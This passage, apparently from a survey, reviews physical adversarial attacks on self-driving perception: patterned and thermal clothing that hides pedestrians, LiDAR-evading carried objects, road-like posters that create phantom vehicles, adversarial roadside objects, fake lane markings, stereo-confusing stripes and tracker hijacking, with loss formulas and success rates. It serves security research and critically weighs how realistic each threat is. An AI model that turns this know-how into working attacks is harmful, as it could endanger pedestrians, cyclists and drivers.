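where β is a short list of numbers for the person's build and θ gives the rotation of each joint. Changing θ from one frame to the next makes the mesh walk. Because every triangle keeps its place in the UV map, the pattern stays attached to the same part of the body.

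Zhou, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion*, dressed such a body in a patterned shirt, trousers and hat. A neural network trained to imitate cloth moved the shirt and trousers as the figure walked, with fabrics that ranged from light and soft to heavy and stiff. The attack then lowered a weighted sum of the detector's confidence over the whole walk:

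L = Σₜ wₜ Lₜ, with wₜ = exp(γLₜ) / Σₖ exp(γLₖ)

Lₜ is the confidence for the person in frame t, and γ controls how much the method favours difficult frames. Like *R-PGA*'s rule for choosing difficult views, the method gives the most weight to cases in which the detector still finds its target.

The researchers made the clothes and filmed a person walking, starting 3 metres away, with the camera 2.5 to 3 metres up. Each video lasted about three seconds. They counted a frame as a success if YOLOv3's confidence was below 0.3 or its box barely overlapped the person. They also counted the videos in which the person stayed hidden from YOLOv3 throughout. The video counts below are calculated from the published percentages, based on 48 videos per version.

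| Version of the clothes | Frames hidden | Whole videos hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 86.2% | 19 of 48 |
| Without the hat | 61.7% | 6 of 48 |
| Optimised on single frames | 71.3% | 2 of 48 |
| Without cloth simulation | 56.6% | 1 of 48 |

Cloth simulation, optimisation over the whole walk and the hat all clearly help the attack. The researchers attribute the hat's effect to the head being a strong cue for detectors. But even with the best outfit, the detector found the wearer in about 25 of 180 frames on average, and in most videos it found them at least once. The attack would therefore usually fail against a surveillance camera that needs to detect someone only once. A car might also react to such brief detections, depending on how its tracker handles them.

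The comparison includes no ordinary clothes, so the absolute figures are hard to interpret. The simulated cameras were at elevations of 40 to 70 degrees, and the weakest of the older patterns hid the wearer in 7% of frames at 40 degrees but 53% at 70. The detector may be poor at recognising people from some of these angles, whatever they are wearing.

Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VFACamou*, designed clothes to hide soldiers from drones. Although the intended viewer flies, the simulated camera was only 2 to 18 degrees above the horizontal during optimisation, which is closer to a car's view than in Zhou and colleagues' tests. The loss is the largest overlap between the person and any box that the detector labels "person" with enough confidence:

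L = max over boxes i of IoUᵢ · [confidenceᵢ > threshold] · [classᵢ = person]

The terms in brackets are either 1 or 0 and give no gradient, so the optimisation works by pushing the box off the body. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) combines a similar attack on the box's position with one on its confidence, and disrupts the step that deletes duplicate boxes.

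In simulation, VFACamou hid people from Faster R-CNN in 93% of cases, whether a predicted box had to overlap the person by 50% or by only 1% to count as a detection. The detector therefore rarely placed a "person" box anywhere on the body. AdvTexture's success rate against the same detector fell from 62% at the 50% threshold to 8% at the 1% threshold, so in most of its successes at the 50% threshold, a box still covered part of the person. A driving system could probably use such a box.

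How well the pattern transferred to other detectors depended on the detector used to compute it. The version computed on Faster R-CNN hid 96% of people from Mask R-CNN, a closely related detector, and 56% from YOLOv9. The version computed on YOLOv8 hid 67% from YOLOv8 itself but only 14% from YOLOv9. Success on Faster R-CNN fell from 93% to 59% when the optimisation did not vary the person's size. Yan and colleagues then filmed one person from a drone, wearing clothes printed with the pattern, and found that it still worked as the pose and distance changed.

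Huang and colleagues' AdvSerial attack targets high-mounted roadside cameras. In physical tests, it hid people from YOLOv5 in 74.8% of cases and lowered the detector's mean confidence from 84% to 39%. Such cameras can monitor a crossing or a motorway, but their view from above differs from that of a car's camera.

### Clothes that fool thermal cameras

A thermal camera records heat radiation instead of reflected light, so it can detect people in the dark. Printed colours hardly affect the image, so an attacker has to change the apparent temperature of the clothing. Zhu and colleagues did this by putting insulating patches inside a coat. The patches appear to the camera as dark squares on a warm body, while the coat looks ordinary to the eye.

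The patches can't display a detailed pattern, so the optimisation changes only their positions and angles. The researchers built 3D models of a person and a coat and covered them with thermal photographs taken by day and night, indoors and outdoors. During optimisation, they varied the viewing angle through a full circle and shifted the patches slightly to imitate movement. The loss combines the detector's score for the person with a term that spreads the patches apart.

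The researchers attacked a YOLOv9 detector retrained on thermal images from streets and highways in California. Eight volunteers, each wearing one of three coats, turned in place 3, 5 or 7 metres from a fixed camera. The researchers counted a person as missed unless a detection box had a confidence score of at least 0.7 and overlapped the person enough.

| Coat | Missed indoors | Missed outdoors |
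|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.1% | 8.4% |
| Patches placed at random | 26.5% | 23.0% |
| Patches placed by optimisation | 80.1% | 76.9% |

This is one of the better-controlled clothing studies. The coat with random patches shows that insulation alone explains only part of the effect, and the ordinary coat shows that the detector normally finds people at these distances. However, the high threshold of 0.7 helps the attacker.

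The coat hid 81% of people who stood with their arms hanging, as in the 3D model, but only 61% of those who stood with their arms crossed. Among people sitting down, it hid 78% with arms hanging and 56% with arms crossed. At 5 metres, the success rate stayed above 77% from every direction and was highest from the front and back. It was above 78% at distances of 3 to 8 metres but dropped quickly beyond that, because the patches became too small in the image. In hot weather the pattern faded because the patches approached body temperature.

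The coat transferred poorly to other detectors until the researchers optimised the layout on three models at once. In physical tests, this raised the success rate against DINO, a detector not used in the optimisation, from 19% to 57%.

The retrained detector and street images are relevant to road safety, but the camera was stationary and the attack faded at about the distance where a car at town speed would already need to be braking. A car that combines thermal images with ordinary cameras or LiDAR would also have data from sensors that this coat is not designed to fool.

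### What makes a pedestrian visible to LiDAR

Neither printed cloth nor hidden insulation changes a person's outline much, so both should have little effect on LiDAR. *OBJVanish* therefore tests which changes to a pedestrian's shape cause LiDAR detectors to fail. It places 3D pedestrians in three CARLA scenes and alters one property at a time: the body's structure, whether its parts are connected, the strength of the laser echoes, or what the pedestrian carries.

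The table shows how often detectors found the pedestrian, averaged over the three scenes. PointRCNN and IA-SSD are point-based, and the other four use cells, either alone or with points.

| Change to the pedestrian | PointRCNN | IA-SSD | Average of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 84% | 87% |
| Body structure | 50% | 22% | 84% |
| Connections between parts | 81% | 69% | 74% |
| Echo strength | 73% | 66% | 73% |
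| Carried objects | 35% | 31% | 22% |

Only carried objects defeated all six detectors. These objects add points around the body and change the outline that the detectors have learned to recognise. In a separate test, the researchers covered parts of the body with blocks. Covering the torso hid the pedestrian in 80% of cases, the feet in 78% and the head in 52%. The head therefore seems to matter less to LiDAR detectors than it did to the camera detector in Zhou and colleagues' hat experiment.

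The attack searches for a harmful combination of an object, an action and a position, such as holding an umbrella above the head. A text-to-3D generator turns a written description of the combination into a figure. The software then places the figure in a LiDAR scene and measures the detector's confidence. The attack chooses among words by gradient, using the same kind of softmax as AdvTiles. It selects from 13 everyday objects, so a person can reproduce the result without printing a special shape.

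Before the physical test, the researchers retrained the detectors on about 5,000 frames of real LiDAR data. They then parked a car with a 128-beam LiDAR at a test site, and people walked towards it in ten different poses. An attack succeeded if the detector drew no box for the person or if the IoU was below 0.1. The success rate was 82–91% across the six detectors. It rose to 91–96% with 32 beams, and fell to 72–83% when the person walked across the sensor's view instead of towards it. The lower figures are more relevant to someone crossing the road.

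However, people carrying randomly chosen objects went undetected 71% of the time on average, compared with 88% for the optimised combinations. Most of the effect therefore comes from the detectors' existing difficulty with people carrying objects, which puts someone carrying a large box at risk even without an attacker. The detectors were trained on KITTI, a 2012 dataset that may include few people with bulky loads. If more varied training data helps here as much as it did with Tu and colleagues' rooftop objects, it could prevent much of this attack.

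The success criterion also needs careful reading, because a pedestrian counts as hidden even if the detector only shifts their box 50 centimetres sideways. The box is so small that this shift reduces the IoU to 0.09. Even when no box appears, the laser pulses return from the body and the object, so a driving system that stops for any solid obstacle in its path, whatever its class, could still react. The researchers tested only LiDAR and suggest optimising shape and appearance together in future, which would threaten cameras as well.

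### How close the tests come to a car's view

Hard braking from 50 km/h takes about 14 metres, not counting the distance travelled during reaction time. A shirt that hides a pedestrian only within 9 metres would therefore take effect after the car should have begun to brake, and would do harm mainly if the car released the brakes when it stopped detecting her. At 30 km/h, hard braking takes about 5 metres, so the distances in these studies are more relevant because the shirt could take effect before the car has to brake.

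Wang and colleagues' distance test of AdvTiles shows that results at close range don't necessarily hold farther away. In simulation, the AdvTiles clothes hid 96% of people at 3 metres and 61% at 9 metres, while random camouflage hid 17% and 32%, so the advantage of AdvTiles shrank from 79 percentage points to 29. The number of pixels a person occupies matters more than the distance itself. With the same field of view, Waymo's 17-megapixel camera would show a person at 30 metres about as many pixels tall as a nuScenes camera shows one at 9 metres. Sharper cameras may therefore let an adversarial pattern work from farther away, even though they also help the detector.

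*MotionPatch* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to reproducing what a car sees. The study reconstructs 88 street scenes from camera images and LiDAR data in Waymo's public dataset, and keeps 18 of them for testing. It adds 14 animated people, with paths to walk and movements from a motion library. At each pixel, the software draws whichever is nearer, the person or the scene, so a parked car can hide a person's legs. The lighting on each person also matches the scene, including light from nearby lamps in the dark.

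The loss has a term that penalises sudden recoveries by the detector:

L = [1/(T − 1)] Σₜ (higher score − lower score), for each pair of neighbouring frames

T is the number of frames. If three successive scores are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, the differences are 0.6 and 0.5, and the penalty is their average, 0.55. The method treats the lower score in each pair as fixed, so it can reduce the penalty only by lowering the higher score. Otherwise it could also reduce the penalty by raising the lower score, which would make the person easier to detect.

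*MotionPatch* reports better results than earlier clothing attacks and includes physical tests with changing light, movement and partial cover. It also shows that older patches can perform poorly in these more realistic scenes, even when the attacker knows the detector. The 2019 AdvPatch had a success rate of 41% against YOLOv5 in scenes from Waymo but 15% in those from nuScenes. Its average across three detectors and three driving datasets was 23%.

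However, the detectors in *MotionPatch* are general-purpose models trained on everyday photographs, and they process each image separately. The table compares the conditions in *MotionPatch* with those in the other main studies.

| Study | View | Distance | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AdvTiles* | Simulated camera, street backgrounds | 3–9 m | General-purpose |
| Zhou and colleagues | Surveillance camera | From 3 m in physical tests | General-purpose |
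| *VFACamou* | Drone | Varied | General-purpose |
| Zhu and colleagues | Fixed thermal camera | 3–10 m | Retrained on street images |
| *OBJVanish* | LiDAR on a parked car | Varied | Trained for driving |
| *MotionPatch* | Cameras on a car, reconstructed scenes | Varies along a walk | General-purpose |

None of these studies tested whether a moving car would brake for a real person in adversarial clothing. *Dynamic Deception* describes an earlier attack in the CARLA simulator that used patterned clothes to make the driving model Transfuser speed up and hit pedestrians who were standing still. 3D2Fool's pedestrian test was also simulated, but it measured distance estimates, not braking.

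The results are still concerning because some patterns transfer well between detectors. For example, AdvTiles clothes with patterns computed to fool YOLOv8 hid 63% of people from YOLO26, a 2026 model. Someone who wears such clothes to avoid surveillance could unintentionally become harder for a car's cameras to detect. LiDAR and radar should provide some protection.

### Cyclists, scooter riders, wheelchair users and children

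*Vulnerable road user detection* (Mannion, 2019) describes pedestrians and especially cyclists as among the hardest objects for driving systems to detect accurately. A search of the preprint server arXiv for adversarial attacks on cyclists returned no papers. The search may have missed work that uses other terms, but cyclists have received far less attention than pedestrians.

Results for pedestrians may not apply to cyclists. A cyclist's back is visible to the traffic behind and moves less than a walker's, so a printed pattern could work well there. But many camera detectors report the rider and the bicycle as separate objects, so the car might still detect the bicycle when the rider is hidden. It could then predict the wrong movement, as the Uber test car did in Tempe.

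The closest evidence on wheelchair users comes from Zhu and colleagues' experiments, in which the thermal coat hid seated volunteers slightly less often than standing ones. These volunteers were not in wheelchairs, though, and a wheelchair would cover part of the body and add its own shape. In *OBJVanish*, a wheelchair appears only as an object that a standing person pushes. The finding that LiDAR detectors fail on unfamiliar outlines suggests testing them on wheelchair users and scooter riders even without an attack. The experiments described here provide no direct evidence about scooter riders.

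Children differ from adults in size as well as shape. Zhou and colleagues simulated a standard-size man, and Zhu and colleagues used a digital model 1.75 metres tall. At 30 metres, a child 1.2 metres tall would appear about 46 pixels high in a nuScenes camera, compared with 65 for an adult of 1.7 metres. A smaller image leaves less room for an adversarial pattern, but it also gives the detector less to recognise. Tests on adults therefore can't establish whether children are easier or harder to hide.

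## Attacks through roads, signs and roadside objects

Researchers have designed posters, roadside objects and painted cars that disturb the detection of unaltered road users nearby and can make a detector miss an ordinary car. An attacker needs access to a stretch of road but not to the victim's car or clothes. Work on roadside attacks began with traffic signs. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *A comprehensive survey of physical adversarial vulnerabilities in autonomous driving systems* that a quarter of published physical attacks target signs.

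### Altered stop signs

*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017) introduced RP2, a method for computing stickers that make a model misread a sign. It looks for the change in colour δ that minimises

size(M·δ) + NPS(M·δ) + E[ J(f(x + T(M·δ)), y*) ]

M is a mask that confines the change to the stickers, and NPS is the non-printability score. In the last term, x is a photo of the sign, T fits the stickers to the sign's position in that photo, and J measures how far the classifier f is from giving the chosen wrong label y*. E averages over photos taken in different conditions. With black and white stickers on a real stop sign, the classifier gave the wrong label in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of frames from a moving car. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) reports that the wrong label in the laboratory test was a 45 mph speed limit.

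Earlier the same month, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, argued that a moving car sees a sign from many distances and would misread an altered one from only a few of them. They altered 100 photos of stop signs by three methods, printed them on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, to imitate a full-size sign a few metres away. From 0.5 metres, YOLO detected 65% of the plain signs and 29% of those altered by the most effective method. From 1.5 metres, it detected 28% and 27%.

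At the longer distance YOLO also missed most of the plain signs, so the attack had few detections to suppress. The researchers had also computed each pattern from a single photo, without EOT. In a parallel test on a classifier, one method worked better from 1.5 metres than from 0.5, probably because its patterns were coarser.

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, then ran YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the RP2 team's own videos. Both detectors found the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones. RP2's classifier had received small images cropped closely around the sign, which probably removed most of the variation in distance and angle. A detector has to locate the sign itself, its boxes are usually inexact, and it processes the surroundings too. Lu and colleagues saw no evidence that a pattern could still work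 under these conditions, but they did not rule it out.

*Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* appeared in December 2017, and *ShapeShifter* fooled Faster R-CNN in spring 2018. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) extended RP2 with posters and stickers that made a detector ignore a real stop sign from varying distances and angles. Other stickers made it report stop signs where there were none. These attacks needed much larger changes than the early digital ones. According to *ShapeShifter*, people would probably notice its pattern but would still recognise the stop sign. Researchers have since tried sign attacks on commercial cars.

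*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) raises the more practical objection that anyone who wants to disable a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down. A self-driving car must cope with missing signs anyway, because wind also blows them over. This is a good reason not to overrate sign attacks, but it applies less to attacks that hide other vehicles, which a vandal cannot so easily remove from view.

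### How a pattern affects the objects around it

In a detector such as YOLO, pixels outside a box can influence its label, which makes remote attacks possible. Lu and colleagues pointed this out as one of the differences between detectors and classifiers. Their first study hints at this influence, as cropping away the background lowered YOLO's detection rate for plain signs from 30% to 11%.

The influence comes partly from the receptive field, the area of the image that a single feature depends on. A convolutional network computes each feature from a small window of the layer below, often 3 by 3. If every layer also halves the resolution, a feature depends on 3 by 3 pixels after one layer, 7 by 7 after two and 63 by 63 after five. In a deep network, a feature at the centre of a car can depend on pixels well outside the car.

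Transformers can connect more distant places through attention, which computes a new feature at location i as a weighted sum of features from other locations:

yᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

Here vⱼ is the information from location j, and the weights aᵢⱼ add up to 1. If the weights at a car's location are 0.7 for the car and 0.3 for a patterned post beside it, the post supplies 30% of the new feature. Training should lead the model to give an irrelevant post little weight, but an attacker can search for a pattern that increases that weight.

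In bird's-eye-view (BEV) detectors, a pattern that only one camera sees can also alter the part of the detector's map that another camera covers. A single image does not determine an object's distance, so a model may spread a pixel's features over several map cells along the line of sight, including cells behind the object. Later layers mix neighbouring cells, which may come from different cameras, and some models also merge in maps from earlier moments.

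### Posters that look like road

In *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!*, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) use a flat poster on the road to make a BEV detector report a vehicle that is not there. Their method, AdvRoad, produces posters that resemble the road surface, whereas the earlier AdvPoster was effective but very conspicuous.

It trains two networks against each other. A generator turns a list of random numbers into a poster, and a discriminator learns to tell the posters from more than 2,000 aerial photos of real road. The generator tries to reduce

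L = L_style + λ · L_detector

L_style is low when the discriminator classifies the poster as real road. L_detector is the detector's training loss, calculated as if a vehicle stood where the poster lies, and λ sets the balance between the two. During this training, the software masks the real vehicles in each scene so that they do not dilute the gradient. In a second stage, it freezes the generator and adjusts the random numbers to suit one scene, keeping them close to their starting values so that the poster still looks like road.

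The main test used 2,000 poster positions in nuScenes scenes, all 7 to 10 metres ahead of or behind the car. An attack counted as successful if the detector placed a box within 2 metres of the poster's centre. The table gives the success rates for three BEV detectors, each tested with two image-processing networks (ResNet-50 and Swin).

| Detector | Random pattern | Photo of a real vehicle | AdvRoad |
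|---|---|---|---|
| BEVDet, ResNet-50 | 8% | 30% | 63% |
| BEVDet, Swin | 2% | 26% | 60% |
| BEVDet4D, ResNet-50 | 3% | 45% | 49% |
| BEVDet4D, Swin | 1% | 23% | 39% |
| BEVFormer, ResNet-50 | 1% | 6% | 45% |
| BEVFormer, Swin | 2% | 21% | 37% |

On one version of BEVDet4D, the control, a flat picture of a vehicle, worked almost as well as AdvRoad, so the detector's weakness there has little to do with adversarial optimisation. AdvRoad's main advantage in that case is that a driver is less likely to notice it. The disguise makes the attack somewhat less effective, since the undisguised AdvPoster reached 91% on BEVDet and 83% on BEVFormer.

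These rates overstate the threat. The researchers counted boxes with a confidence as low as 0.1, which a driving system might discard. The 63% rate for BEVDet is also for posters adapted to the scene. Posters straight from the generator, which an attacker could use without studying the location, succeeded in 23% of cases.

The attack's short range also seems to make it better suited to slow traffic. At 50 km/h, a car takes about 0.2 seconds to drive from 10 metres to 7 metres from the poster, long enough for a nuScenes camera to take two or three images. Wang and colleagues note that a driving system may dismiss an object as noise if it appears in only one or two frames. At 20 km/h, the camera would take six or seven images. In a further test on KITTI scenes, the attack worked best at 9 to 10 metres and weakened farther away.

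For a physical test, the team trained a detector for its own camera and printed one of the posters. The detector reported a false vehicle in 49% of cases in sunlight, 28% in shade and 20% indoors. Wrinkling the poster or covering part of it left the rate above 40%. However, the detector used only a camera. A poster has almost no height, so a LiDAR should measure flat road there, and a system that requires both sensors to agree would reject the false vehicle.

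### An adversarial car in traffic

An attack can also hide objects at a distance from the altered one. In *Adv3D*, Li, Lian and Chen (2023) represented a car as a NeRF, kept its shape fixed and changed its texture to lower a detector's confidence in every object in the scene. For each predicted box with confidence P, the loss is −log(1 − P), as in Tu and colleagues' rooftop attack but without the weighting by overlap. This loss concentrates the attack on the objects detected with the highest confidence. The researchers averaged this loss over many street scenes and car positions. In one example, confidence in the surrounding objects fell from 0.6 to 0.4, so they disappeared at the 0.6 threshold used for the picture.

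On nuScenes, the adversarial car reduced BEVDet's mAP from 0.307 to 0.132. An ordinary car in its place reduced it to 0.234, about two-fifths of that fall. The ordinary car blocks the view of other objects, and the benchmark penalises the detector for correctly finding it, because the researchers did not add it to the list of real objects. Making only the front, side or rear adversarial reduced mAP to about 0.15, almost as low as the full texture did.

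The texture worked best when the car was close or side-on, presumably because more of it was visible. It also transferred between detectors. Li and colleagues considered DETR3D the most resistant and suggested that this was because it samples the image at single points and so picks up less of the adversarial texture. But DETR3D also had the highest score before the attack. Under textures made using the same three other detectors, it kept 49% to 61% of that score, while a version of BEVFormer kept 61% to 70% of its own, so the comparison gives little support to the explanation.

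### Painted objects beside the road

In *SABER*, Li, Xiang and colleagues (2025) criticise *Adv3D* for pasting the car into images without working out which objects should block it from view. Their attack uses a free-standing object about the height of a person, initially a grey cylinder. The software places it in the 3D scene, draws it consistently for all six cameras and hides any part behind a nearer object.

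The loss combines the detector's confidence in the target vehicles, the accuracy of their boxes, and the similarity between the BEV maps with and without the adversarial object. The last term favours objects that disturb the whole map, but adding it only reduced BEVDet's mAP from 0.131 to 0.130, so it apparently contributed little. Colour had a much larger effect than shape. Without the check for hidden parts, changing only the colour lowered mAP from 0.263 to 0.136, while changing only the shape lowered it to 0.252.

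In the main test, the objects stood 10 centimetres from the rear corners of target vehicles. The first three columns of figures give mAP. The last column gives the reduction in correctly detected vehicles compared with grey objects in the same places. A detection counts as correct if its box has an IoU of at least 0.3.

| Detector | No added objects | Grey objects | Adversarial objects | Vehicle detections lost |
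|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVDet | 0.309 | 0.275 | 0.160 | 45% |
| BEVDet4D | 0.314 | 0.288 | 0.184 | 44% |
| BEVFormer | 0.370 | 0.352 | 0.210 | 25% |

The grey objects show that blocking the view explains only a small part of the damage. When the software always drew the objects in front, the losses rose to 61%, 53% and 41%, so studies that paste an object into the image without accounting for occlusion probably exaggerate its effect.

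These results come from tests with 15 objects, which is a lot for an attacker to install unnoticed. In a separate test, the researchers placed objects at random, fully visible positions 7 to 27 metres from the car. A single adversarial object reduced vehicle detections by 18%, and ten reduced them by 79%. An object does not have to stand exactly where the attacker planned, though. One designed to stand half a metre from the target caused a loss of 45% at 10 centimetres and 40% at 3 metres.

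The vehicles nearest the self-driving car were the hardest to hide, with a loss of 37% within 20 metres, 78% between 20 and 40 metres, and 93% between 40 and 60. In town, the 37% figure is the most relevant to emergency braking. The attack may also endanger cyclists. In the comparison with *Adv3D*, average precision for bicycles was 0.003 with the SABER objects and 0.046 with the adversarial cars. However, that comparison left out realistic occlusion, and bicycles are difficult to detect even without an attack.

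The SABER team also printed a texture and photographed the textured object beside real vehicles, moving one camera through six positions to imitate a car's surround view. In different examples, the detector misplaced a vehicle, reported a vehicle that was not there, and mistook the object for two pedestrians. In another, an object visible only on the right disturbed a prediction on the left, as expected from a model that merges camera views. The experiment shows that such errors can happen, but the team reports no success rate.

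### Markings that mislead lane keeping

A pattern on the road can also affect steering directly. A lane-keeping system estimates where the lane runs and steers towards its centre, so false markings can lead the car off course without hiding or creating any object. At 50 km/h, a 2-degree error in the lane's estimated direction makes the car drift sideways by about half a metre per second. At that rate, a car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane would cross the line in less than two seconds.

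*Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) describes an experiment in which adversarial markings led Tesla's Autopilot along a fake lane into oncoming traffic. This result is more direct than a drop in a detector's score because the markings changed the path of a commercial car. However, the experiment used software from 2022 or earlier, so it does not show how current versions would respond. In 2021, Sato and colleagues attacked automated lane centring with road patterns that looked like dirt.

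A second sensor may help less against false lane markings than against the posters. Real lane markings are also flat, so a LiDAR could not distinguish the two by height. A stored map of the lanes or the movement of other traffic would be a better check.

### Stripes that confuse stereo cameras

A stereo camera uses two lenses a small distance apart. Software matches each point in the left image to the same point in the right image and measures the sideways shift between them, called disparity. Distance then follows from

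Z = f · B / d

where Z is the distance, f the focal length in pixels, B the distance between the lenses and d the disparity. For a camera with f = 1,000 pixels and B = 0.3 metres, an obstacle 15 metres away has a disparity of 20 pixels.

Now suppose that the obstacle has stripes that repeat every 5 pixels in the image. A stripe matches its true partner at 20 pixels, but it also matches the neighbouring stripes at 15 and 25. Those matches would put the obstacle at 20 or 12 metres. *DepthVanish* (2025) expresses the ambiguity as

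C(x, d) ≈ C(x, d + n·s)

C is the matching cost, which measures how poorly pixel x in the left image matches the pixel shifted by d in the right image. The pattern repeats every s pixels, and n is any whole number. The software searches for the disparity d with the lowest cost, but several disparities have almost the same low cost.

*Illusion of Depth* (Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues, September 2026) showed that an attacker can exploit this ambiguity with simple repeating patterns and no adversarial machine learning. It traces the weakness to how stereo cameras sample pixels and are calibrated. For example, if the edge of a stripe falls between two pixels in one image but not in the other, the true match becomes slightly worse and the camera can select a false one instead. On the ZED2, a widely sold stereo camera, an attacker could make an obstacle appear up to 20 metres farther away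 or 12 metres closer.

The researchers tested two commercial cameras, two standard matching algorithms, three deep learning models and a model that combines stereo images with LiDAR. The learned models had a similar weakness. By contrast, *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) found that patches computed by conventional adversarial optimisation transferred poorly between stereo models.

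A repeating pattern does not always mislead stereo models, however. In *DepthVanish*, the estimated distance to a patch with a simple repeating pattern was 7.1 metres, close to the true distance of 7 metres. The results may differ partly because many stereo models combine the matching costs of neighbouring pixels, so ordinary surroundings can help to resolve the ambiguity in a small patch. The choice of pattern and model evidently matters as well.

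*Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (University of Florida, 2026) describes projecting a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, which made the perception system place part of the vehicle too close. This depth error triggered emergency braking in a widely used autonomous driving framework, even when the attack lasted only half a second. In CARLA, Bhupathiraju and colleagues found the attack feasible at up to 40 km/h, a speed at which a car covers 5.6 metres in half a second.

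The sudden braking is a meaningful system-level result because it can cause a rear-end collision. Making an obstacle seem farther away could be more dangerous, because the car might brake too late, but the braking test does not demonstrate that. Fences and other regularly spaced objects produce the same ambiguity, so the problem can also arise without an attacker.

### Cost, placement and visibility

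With a conventional patch, the attacker has to alter every object they want to hide. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, placed a patch at the centre of each object in everyday photos. Averaged over three detectors, mAP was 28% with these patches and 54% with plain grey ones. A single SABER object at a random position reduced BEVDet's mAP by about a fifth compared with a grey object. The comparison is rough because the datasets and detectors differ, but it suggests that an attacker who cannot alter the target loses much of the effect.

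| Attack | Where the attacker puts it | Main error | What people would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch by Zhu and colleagues | On each target | Missed objects | A patterned panel |
| *Adv3D* | On another car nearby | Missed objects around it | A strangely painted car |
| SABER | Beside target vehicles | Missed or misplaced vehicles | Patterned roadside objects |
| AdvRoad | Flat on the road | A false vehicle | A patch resembling road |
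| Stereo pattern | On an obstacle, or projected onto it | Wrong distance | Stripes or checks |

The stereo attack needs the least preparation because it involves no training. Computing a SABER object took 14 to 57 hours on eight graphics processors, depending on the detector, but the attacker can reuse it in many scenes. AdvRoad's best results require a new poster for each location. *Adv3D* requires a whole car, but the car can move with the traffic, whereas a poster or post can only affect vehicles that come near it.

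An attack can last longer if it is hard to notice. Someone may remove a strange object from the road, and a human safety driver may recognise it in time to intervene. AdvRoad avoids attention by resembling its surroundings. Stripes are common enough to go unnoticed, and a pattern that confuses a stereo camera might not look suspicious on a fence or the back of a lorry.

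## When a perception error changes how the car drives

Most of the results so far are model-level, meaning they measure errors in one model's output. A system-level effect is a change in what the vehicle does, such as braking for nothing, running a stop sign or hitting someone. A wrong bounding box may not change how the vehicle drives, because the rest of the driving system can correct it at several points.

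Few researchers test how an attack affects the whole driving system. Shen and colleagues found system-level tests in only 25% of the older work they reviewed, and in 7% of the work on camera object detection. In a comparable review of drone security, every attack study included one. In *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues (2026) found 21 papers that met their criteria among 9,748 search results from 2017 to 2024. Most of the 21 used simulators, and only one reported crashes into pedestrians. They also found little research into why some attacks on a model don't change how the car drives.

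### How long a pedestrian has to stay hidden

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres a second. It takes 0.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s². Its stopping distance is

v·t + v²/(2a) = 13.9 × 0.5 + 13.9²/(2 × 7) = 6.9 + 13.8 ≈ 21 metres

If a pedestrian in the car's path first becomes visible at 60 metres, the car can travel 39 metres before it is too late to stop. That takes 2.8 seconds, or about 28 frames at 10 frames a second. If an attack has a 90% chance of hiding her in each frame, independently of the others, it has about a 5% chance (0.9²⁸) of hiding her in all 28.

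Even a late detection lowers the impact speed. If the car first detects her at 15 metres, it hits her at about 32 km/h instead of 50. If it first detects her at 10 metres, it hits her at about 44 km/h.

In practice, the frames are not independent. Neighbouring frames show the pattern from almost the same angle and in the same light, so a detector that misses her in one will probably miss her in the next. In the extreme case, an attack works in every frame of nine approaches and in no frame of the tenth. Its success rate per frame is still 90%, but it hides her throughout 90% of approaches. If each success or failure lasts half a second, the car has about six independent chances to detect her, and the attack hides her throughout just over half of approaches.

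Zhou and colleagues' clothing experiment suggests that detection errors can be strongly correlated across frames. Their best outfit failed to hide the wearer in about one frame in seven, yet it hid the wearer throughout 19 of 48 videos. If failures were independent from frame to frame, that would almost never happen in videos of this length.

### What the tracker remembers

The 5% figure also assumes that the car reacts to a single detection, but most systems wait for a tracker to confirm it. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu et al., 2019) describes the usual design. A Kalman filter, which estimates each object's position and velocity, predicts where the object will be in the next frame. The software matches new boxes to these predictions by their overlap. It creates a track only after detecting an object in H consecutive frames, and deletes the track after R frames without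 a match. At 10 frames a second, H is typically 2 frames (0.2 seconds) and R is typically 20 frames (2 seconds).

These rules can help either the attacker or the pedestrian. If the attack hides her from the start, the car needs two detections in a row to begin a track. If frames are independent and the attack succeeds in 90% of them, it would keep a track from starting in about 78% of approaches, compared with 5% if a single detection were enough. But if the car is already tracking her when the attack starts to work, the attack has to hide her for 20 frames in a row, which would happen in at most 22% of approaches.

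The tracker deletes a track after R consecutive frames without a detection, and at 30 frames a second, R is 60. Jia and colleagues calculated that an attack on detection alone would need a success rate above 98% to erase an existing track. Even at 98%, a given run of 60 independent frames would contain no detection only 30% of the time. Without new detections, however, the tracker can only predict the pedestrian's position. If she changes direction, the car may continue to track her in the wrong place.

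An attacker can also exploit the tracker's memory through an attack called tracker hijacking. The pattern briefly removes an object's real box and creates a false one slightly to the side. The tracker matches the false box to the existing track and estimates that the object is moving sideways. When the real box returns, it may be too far from the predicted position to match. The false track then continues for up to R frames, while the real object has no track for H frames.

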